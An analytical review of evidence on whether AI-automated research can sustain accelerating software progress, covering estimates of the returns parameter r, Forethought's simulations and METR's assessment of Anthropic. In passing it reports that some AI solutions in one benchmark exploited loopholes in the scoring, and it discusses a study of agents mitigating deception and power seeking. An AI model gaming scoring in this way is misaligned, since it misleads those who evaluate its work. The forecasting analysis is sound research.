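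Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent through about a hundred experiments over ten weeks as it designed an unusual type of image-recognition network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rose from 69.7% to 96.6%, and the agent's first accepted idea produced 79.5% of that gain. The idea was to add a feedforward layer, a standard part of almost every Transformer, so the gain reflects the weak starting design more than the agent's luck. The first idea's share falls to 56% if progress is measured by proportional cuts in the error rate.

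The agent then reached a plateau. Only six of 29 further ideas helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. Progress resumed when the researchers gave it access to published papers and allowed it to change the code more freely. The share of its proposals that changed the code, rather than only settings, rose from 5% to 76%. The model was the same, so the ideas it reached had depended partly on its tools and instructions. But accuracy rose by only another 1.5 points, and this was a single run in which several things changed at once.

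AI models rarely produced novel solutions to the 36 tasks in *Beyond Final Scores*. Li and colleagues examined 252 solutions, taking the best of each model's three attempts at each task. They judged only three to be novel, while 111 combined several known techniques and another 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring. All three novel solutions used familiar components in unexpected ways, and none came from the model with the highest average score.

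Repeated attempts also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models, from 0.24 in average score to 0.12 when each model kept its best of three attempts. The models therefore differed more in how reliably they found good solutions than in which ones they could find. Li and colleagues ran these tests in June and July 2026, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. They did not apply the same novelty test to human solutions, most of which would probably also combine known techniques.

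### Did AI beat 28 researchers by choosing better?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compares AI agents with human researchers. Teams of five agents had up to 48 hours to reduce each of ten problems in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For seven of the problems, 28 experienced researchers also submitted a total of 30 ideas. On each of these seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

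The agents had far more ideas to choose from. Each team's best method was the best of about 150, while people supplied about four ideas per problem. If human and AI ideas had come from the same distribution, the best of about 154 would have been an AI idea 97% of the time, and AI would have won all seven contests about 82% of the time. The agents could also learn from their results, whereas the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and no chance to revise it. The AI victory is therefore strong evidence that AI can test many ideas cheaply, but not that a typical AI idea was better than a human one. Chen and colleagues also do not treat it as a direct comparison.

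In the same study, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. Without one, the agents searched narrowly. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods belonged to one family, and for power seeking, 95% did.

The agents' narrowness was partly avoidable. When Chen and colleagues made agents discard proposals that an AI judge rated unoriginal, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, but in a broader test of behaviour one did better than before and the other did worse. The human ideas had scored only 36 and 41 for novelty, about the same as the agents' usual methods.

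### Discoveries that experts did not expect

Mathematics from later in 2026 provides much stronger evidence that AI researchers reach different ideas. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies two n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that most experts had believed n log n was the best possible. He had helped find the first algorithm to achieve n log n, and the new one builds directly on that work. After studying the new paper hard for two weeks, he understood only a small part of it.

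The same release included a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners use to break signals into frequencies. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a stronger result from November 24. OpenAI proved that, in a standard theoretical model of computation, the transform needs about n times the square root of log n operations for n data points, and no fewer. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a decades-old belief about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

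These discoveries are hard to explain as easy ideas that people had not bothered to pursue. Experts had searched for better multiplication algorithms for decades and had come to think that none existed. If researchers can be this wrong about whether better ideas remain, a plateau in human progress is weak evidence that ideas have run out. The estimate that agents could add a week to a month of human work is also outdated after these discoveries, though they don't undermine the claim that each generation can reach better ideas.

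Reach in mathematics may not translate into software efficiency, however. The saving in multiplication is far too small to matter on any real computer, and Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls the October transform faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense." A computer can also check a formal proof with little computation, while testing a new training method may require a large experiment. A published proof doesn't show how many attempts failed before it, so some of what looks like reach may come from an enormous number of draws.

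Unusual ideas are not necessarily good, either. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals, based on papers available in 2025, with the work that researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that most were weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. But nobody tested those proposals, and experts may underrate unusual ideas. Before October, for example, many would presumably have given low marks to a plan to multiply numbers in fewer than n log n steps.

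*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) treats research productivity as the product of four stages: finding questions, generating ideas, turning them into designs and testing them. Its authors expect people to keep an advantage in judgement, especially where data are scarce. The October results weaken that expectation for generating ideas in mathematics. In AI research, the four stages could improve at very different rates, and a rise in overall productivity would not show whether AI was running more tests, choosing them better or drawing ideas from a new pool.

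## Can the returns measured in past AI research be projected forward as a constant?

Forecasters usually estimate r for AI research from past software progress, nearly all of which was made by people. They compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew, then apply that ratio to a future in which AI does the research. This works only if r is constant, and most of the data can't show whether it was constant even in the past.

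### How forecasters estimate r for software

Many current estimates go back to the 2024 survey by Erdil and colleagues, which compares four ways of fitting the standard growth equation. The simplest divides one growth rate by another:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update raises its playing strength, and Erdil and colleagues convert those gains into the extra computing time that would have the same effect. They measure research effort by the number of tests developers run on proposed changes, which is about the closest this literature comes to counting draws from the distribution of ideas. They estimate r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.1.

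The table adds central estimates for other kinds of software. Forethought collected them in its March 2025 report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson.

| Field | Measure of research effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | Authors of papers | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Authors of papers | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors of papers | 1.6 |
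| Solvers for logic puzzles | Authors of papers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | Programming jobs and computer science degrees | 4 |

For comparison, Epoch AI puts r for the whole US economy at about 0.25.

Only the chess estimate uses a detailed record of progress. For four other fields, the only output data is a single average growth rate. With one data point per field, nobody can check how well the equation fits or whether r changed during the period. The ranges are also wide. For image recognition, the 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the direction of the feedback loop is uncertain.

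Measuring effort is just as hard. The number of people working on the leading chess programs grows faster than the number working on all game-playing software, because it starts from a lower base, so using it gives a lower r. Erdil and colleagues would like to use the data to choose between such measures, but they often find that no measure fits better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that research effort makes no difference to progress.

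### Flaws in the data and the model

Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and the growth equation are flawed. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as residual connections, a design feature that came from image recognition. The equation was built for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but forecasters now apply it to AI labour that could grow a thousandfold within a few years.

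They also try a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power. Staff grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 85% a year, spending on computing at 130% and software efficiency at 110%. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research, total effort grew by about 115%, which makes r about 0.96. This is the return to increasing staff and computing power together. In a feedback loop with a fixed stock of chips, only labour grows, and on their central assumption this cuts r by a factor of three, to about 0.3.

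The factor of three depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Labour and computing power are good substitutes in one version of their model, but strong complements in another, which allows for experiments having to grow with the largest models. If they are strong complements, extra AI researchers would achieve little without extra chips, and r for labour alone would fall towards zero as the number of researchers grew.

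Estimates of software progress vary widely too. Cunningham and colleagues list several and assume that research effort triples every year. The table applies that assumption to each estimate.

| Software progress per year | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Initial training, average | 1.0 |
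| 3.5 times | All software | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All software | 2.1 |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row. With r at 1, they calculate that the loop sustains an acceleration if research productivity rises by at least 15% for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude models gained 16 points in that period, so the reported increase is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

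However, their conclusion that the loop falls short is sensitive to r. If r were above about 1.7, a gain of 9% a point would be enough. The highest estimate of r in the table would therefore reverse their conclusion, with no change in how useful AI is to researchers.

### How Forethought arrives at 1.2

Forethought's August 2025 simulation, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses a median r of 1.2. They reached this value by adjusting the estimate for image recognition in five steps.

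| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, better prompts and other work after initial training add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

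The final figure is close to the starting one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The first doubling is a rough average of two estimates: small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought allows for this uncertainty by giving r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of the median to three times the median. If the probability is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r is above 1 is nearly 60%.

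Forethought lowers r from 3 to 1.7 to try to remove the effect of new pools. Larger computers let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody has yet found the easy improvements, so some past progress came from pools that growing computing power had opened. To estimate how much, Forethought compares two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Forethought therefore multiplies r by 9/16, which implies that nearly half of the measured returns would disappear if computers stopped growing. This correction is rough because the two studies may also differ for other reasons.

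The last step already assumes that r falls. Forethought assumes that software can improve by ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching its limits, and that r falls linearly to zero over that range. It expects software to improve by three orders of magnitude by 2030, which lowers r by 0.5. In a variant that starts before full automation, it uses an r of 1.7 instead of 1.2. A forecaster who takes the 1.2 figure and holds it constant therefore combines two incompatible assumptions.

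### Which forecasts let r fall?

Davidson and colleagues hold the exponents for diminishing returns fixed as technology advances. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Growth in their model can also come from better hardware and a larger economy, so this result does not require r for software alone to exceed 1. But the six-year date depends on each sector's exponent staying the same over a far greater range of technology than anyone has observed.

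Forethought's simulation instead assumes that r falls in a straight line as software approaches its ceiling. Forethought warns that this could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen while software is still far from the ceiling if further progress needs enormous experiments, or they might stay near their present level until software is within a factor of ten of it. The distance to the ceiling is also uncertain, ranging from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

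Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which r could fall sooner. First, an algorithm may be close to its limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, improving its use of the chip can at most double its speed. Second, the total cost may be the sum of the costs of two necessary processes. If AI makes only one of them a thousand times cheaper, nearly all the remaining cost lies in the other, and making the first even cheaper barely reduces the total. In both cases, progress speeds up and then stalls, even if the same methods would still work elsewhere.

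A single r can also combine different kinds of improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes the standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Each has its own ratio of output growth to research growth, which forecasters could measure as they do r. The share of tasks cannot exceed 100%, so gains from raising it must end. An r measured while that share was rising could therefore be too high for the period after full automation.

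Even if r stays constant above 1, growth might not keep accelerating, because of the limits on parallel research that Trammell describes. If those limits rise more slowly than the supply of researchers, an explosion comes later or not at all. In his model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion from software alone.

### Three forecasts that start from 1.2

Suppose r is 1.2 when AI takes over research. If ideas come from a single Pareto pool, r stays at 1.2 and progress keeps accelerating indefinitely. If r instead falls linearly with each order of magnitude of improvement, reaching zero at a ceiling ten orders away, it loses 0.12 per order. It then reaches 1, where progress stops accelerating, after about 1.7 orders, or a 46-fold improvement.

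A lognormal distribution of idea quality has no ceiling, but r is roughly inversely proportional to the logarithm of the frontier's ratio to the median idea. Suppose the frontier is four orders of magnitude above the median, which is about how much software would improve in ten years if it doubled every nine months, as in Epoch AI's image-recognition estimate. For r to fall from 1.2 to the threshold of 1, the logarithm has to grow by a fifth, from 4 to 4.8. Software would improve by only 0.8 orders of magnitude, or about sixfold, before r reached the threshold. An exact calculation gives just under one order. The result is the same for any number of equal lognormal components whose gains multiply, so it doesn't depend on a single pool yielding ideas that far above the median.

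The next table applies Forethought's rule for how quickly software doubles to these three paths. Forethought assumes that software doubled every three months before automation and that automation makes doubling eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. Its median value for λα, which measures how strongly the pace of research responds to extra AI labour, is 0.3.

| Path of r from 1.2 | Improvement before r reaches 1 | Time to improve 100,000-fold | Time to improve 100-million-fold |
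|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (Pareto) | Never reaches 1 | About 150 days | About 200 days |
| Straight line to a ceiling | 46-fold | About 200 days | About 3 years |
| Lognormal | 6-fold | About 280 days | About 5 years |

The three forecasts are similar at first. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, so most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. On the straight-line path, progress at its peak is only 11% faster than at the start. The assumption about r matters much more later. By the time software has improved 100-million-fold, it is still doubling faster than at the start if r is constant, but about forty times more slowly on either of the other two paths.

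A new pool of ideas would change the three forecasts in different ways. Suppose a new paradigm opens a pool just like the old one, and its gains multiply those already made. Under the lognormal, software could then improve by nearly five orders of magnitude before r, counting only draws from the new pool, fell to 1. This is five or six times as much as was left in the old pool. Under the Pareto, r in the new pool would again be 1.2, and the pool would bring a temporary burst of progress.

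On the straight-line path, a new paradigm changes r only if it moves the ceiling. If it raises the ceiling by five orders of magnitude, software can improve by five more orders of magnitude before r reaches 1. But a ceiling set by physics would apply to every paradigm. Forethought leaves paradigm shifts out of its simulation and acknowledges that this understates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions. AI might discover a radically better approach, or the current one might stop yielding progress soon after AI takes over the research.

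### When the data span a change of paradigm

Erdil and colleagues' chess data include a change of paradigm in 2020, when Stockfish's developers introduced neural networks and the program's efficiency jumped. An estimate that covers such a change combines the returns to searching one pool of ideas with the gain from moving to another.

Suppose that research doubles D times during the period, that each doubling raises the frontier by r₀ doublings within a pool, and that a new paradigm adds a further J doublings. Then:

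measured r = r₀ + J/D

Suppose r₀ is 0.7 and research doubles six times. A single eightfold jump (three doublings) during that period raises the measured r to 1.2. Projecting 1.2 forward assumes another eightfold jump in every six doublings of research. Without another jump, r would be 0.7, and the feedback loop would slow down from the start.

The length of the period matters as well. With the same jump, measured r would be 1.7 if research had doubled only three times and 0.95 if it had doubled twelve times. If the data had stopped just before the jump, measured r would be 0.7. These figures treat the jump as a one-off. If it also opens a fresh pool of ideas, measured returns stay high for longer. So an estimate can be too low for the future because its data leave out the last paradigm, or too high because they begin shortly before it.

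Statistical methods can stop one jump from distorting an estimate of ordinary progress, and Erdil and colleagues include models with jumps for this reason. But a single jump provides very little evidence about how often others will follow. In the four fields where the data consist of one average growth rate, we can't even tell whether there was a jump.

Growing computing power makes the pools even harder to separate. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. They give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. With 100 units of computing power, capability rises with algorithmic quality only until that quality also reaches 100. After that, more research achieves nothing until someone trains a larger model. Estimates from a period when computing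 power and algorithmic quality both grew would not show that r was about to fall to zero.

### Can many paradigms add up to a constant?

The main argument for projecting a constant is that technologies have improved steadily through many changes of method. Forethought reports that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. These may be overestimates, but they suggest that very high returns can last for decades. In software, Cunningham and colleagues consider historical progress smooth enough to justify dividing one growth rate by the other, although they don't expect it to stay smooth if self-improvement takes off.

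Averaging over many pools could explain such steadiness without a Pareto tail. In the example above, paradigms contributed 0.5 to the measured r of 1.2. If that 0.5 came from a hundred small changes arriving at random, the contribution over the next six doublings of research would typically differ from 0.5 by only about 0.05. If it came from three large changes, it would typically differ by about 0.3, so r could easily fall from 1.2 to 0.9 even if the field were just as fertile. AI research has had few changes as large as the Transformer, so averaging is a weaker reason to expect steady returns there than in a technology with hundreds of separate improvements.

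Averaging also works only if new paradigms arrive proportionally faster when research speeds up. If they depend on outside advances such as better chips, which AI research may not speed up, the past average will overestimate future returns.

Steady past progress is also weaker evidence that r is constant than it seems. Under the lognormal path in the table, r would have been about 2 when the frontier was a hundredth of its present level, and would have fallen to 1.2 by the time AI took over the research. Both values lie inside the 90% range for image recognition, so that estimate is too imprecise to detect a past fall of 40% or to rule out a similar fall in the future.

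Forethought's March 2025 report points out that r must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed amount of hardware can support only so much capability. But the report sees no reason why that limit should be just above the level at which AI can automate research. Its best guess for r is between 1 and 4 with growing computing power, and between 0.5 and 2 without it. The hardware limit is therefore a strong reason to expect r to decline eventually, but it doesn't show that r will fall below 1 during the period a forecast covers.

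### Does faster progress at Anthropic mean higher returns?

Two recent publications cover AI research that AI has helped to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought this was mostly because AI was helping with the research.

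A doubling of the pace doesn't show that r has risen, because research effort rose too. If the research stock is also growing twice as fast, r is unchanged. If it is growing four times as fast, r has halved, and if only 1.5 times as fast, r has risen by a third.

Nobody outside the companies knows which of these is closest. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of effort by weighting each input's growth by its share of research spending, but they found no public data on what companies spend running AI models for research. They cite a statement from OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If all other inputs triple every year and this kind of computing makes up 1% of research spending, such growth would make total effort grow only 7% faster. At 10% of spending, effort would grow about 74% faster, and a constant r could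 eventually account for most of a doubling in pace. OpenAI's figures may not apply to Anthropic, but the result depends heavily on this unknown share of spending.

How long a speedup lasts also matters. Suppose that the research stock triples every year, and AI suddenly doubles the number of ideas researchers try, after which that number keeps tripling every year as before. Progress immediately becomes twice as fast, whatever the value of r. A year later, with r unchanged, progress would be only 20% faster than before AI's boost, because the same flow of new ideas would be adding to a much larger stock. A lasting doubling would therefore be more informative than a brief one, because it would mean that effort was still growing faster than before or that returns had improved.

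METR's estimate also concerns capability on well-specified tasks, which depends on computing power as well as software. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Data from one company can also mislead when companies share improvements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that, with such sharing, the field can sustain an acceleration even if no single company could do so alone. If Anthropic benefits from research done elsewhere, dividing its progress by its own effort would overstate r.

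In the second publication, a post titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and he thinks public estimates of their training computation are typically too high.

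This could mean that outsiders have underestimated r. They usually infer software progress by subtracting the growth of computing power from the growth of capability. Suppose capability has improved as much as if computing power had grown tenfold a year, and outsiders attribute half of this on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 3.2, to software. If the computing power used for training only doubled each year, software must have improved fivefold. With research effort tripling every year, r would then be about 1.5 instead of 1.05.

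But the correction depends on how the error in the estimates has changed over time. If outsiders overestimated training computation by the same factor every year, they still got its growth rate right, and r stays the same. The correction raises r only if that factor has grown.

Kaplan's figures also leave out much of the research effort. A model can take relatively little computation to train because researchers first ran many experiments to find an efficient method. Those experiments also use computing power, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures therefore suggest that software progress was fast, but they don't show how much research each doubling took. To find out whether r is changing, Anthropic would have to measure both software progress and research effort over at least two separate periods.
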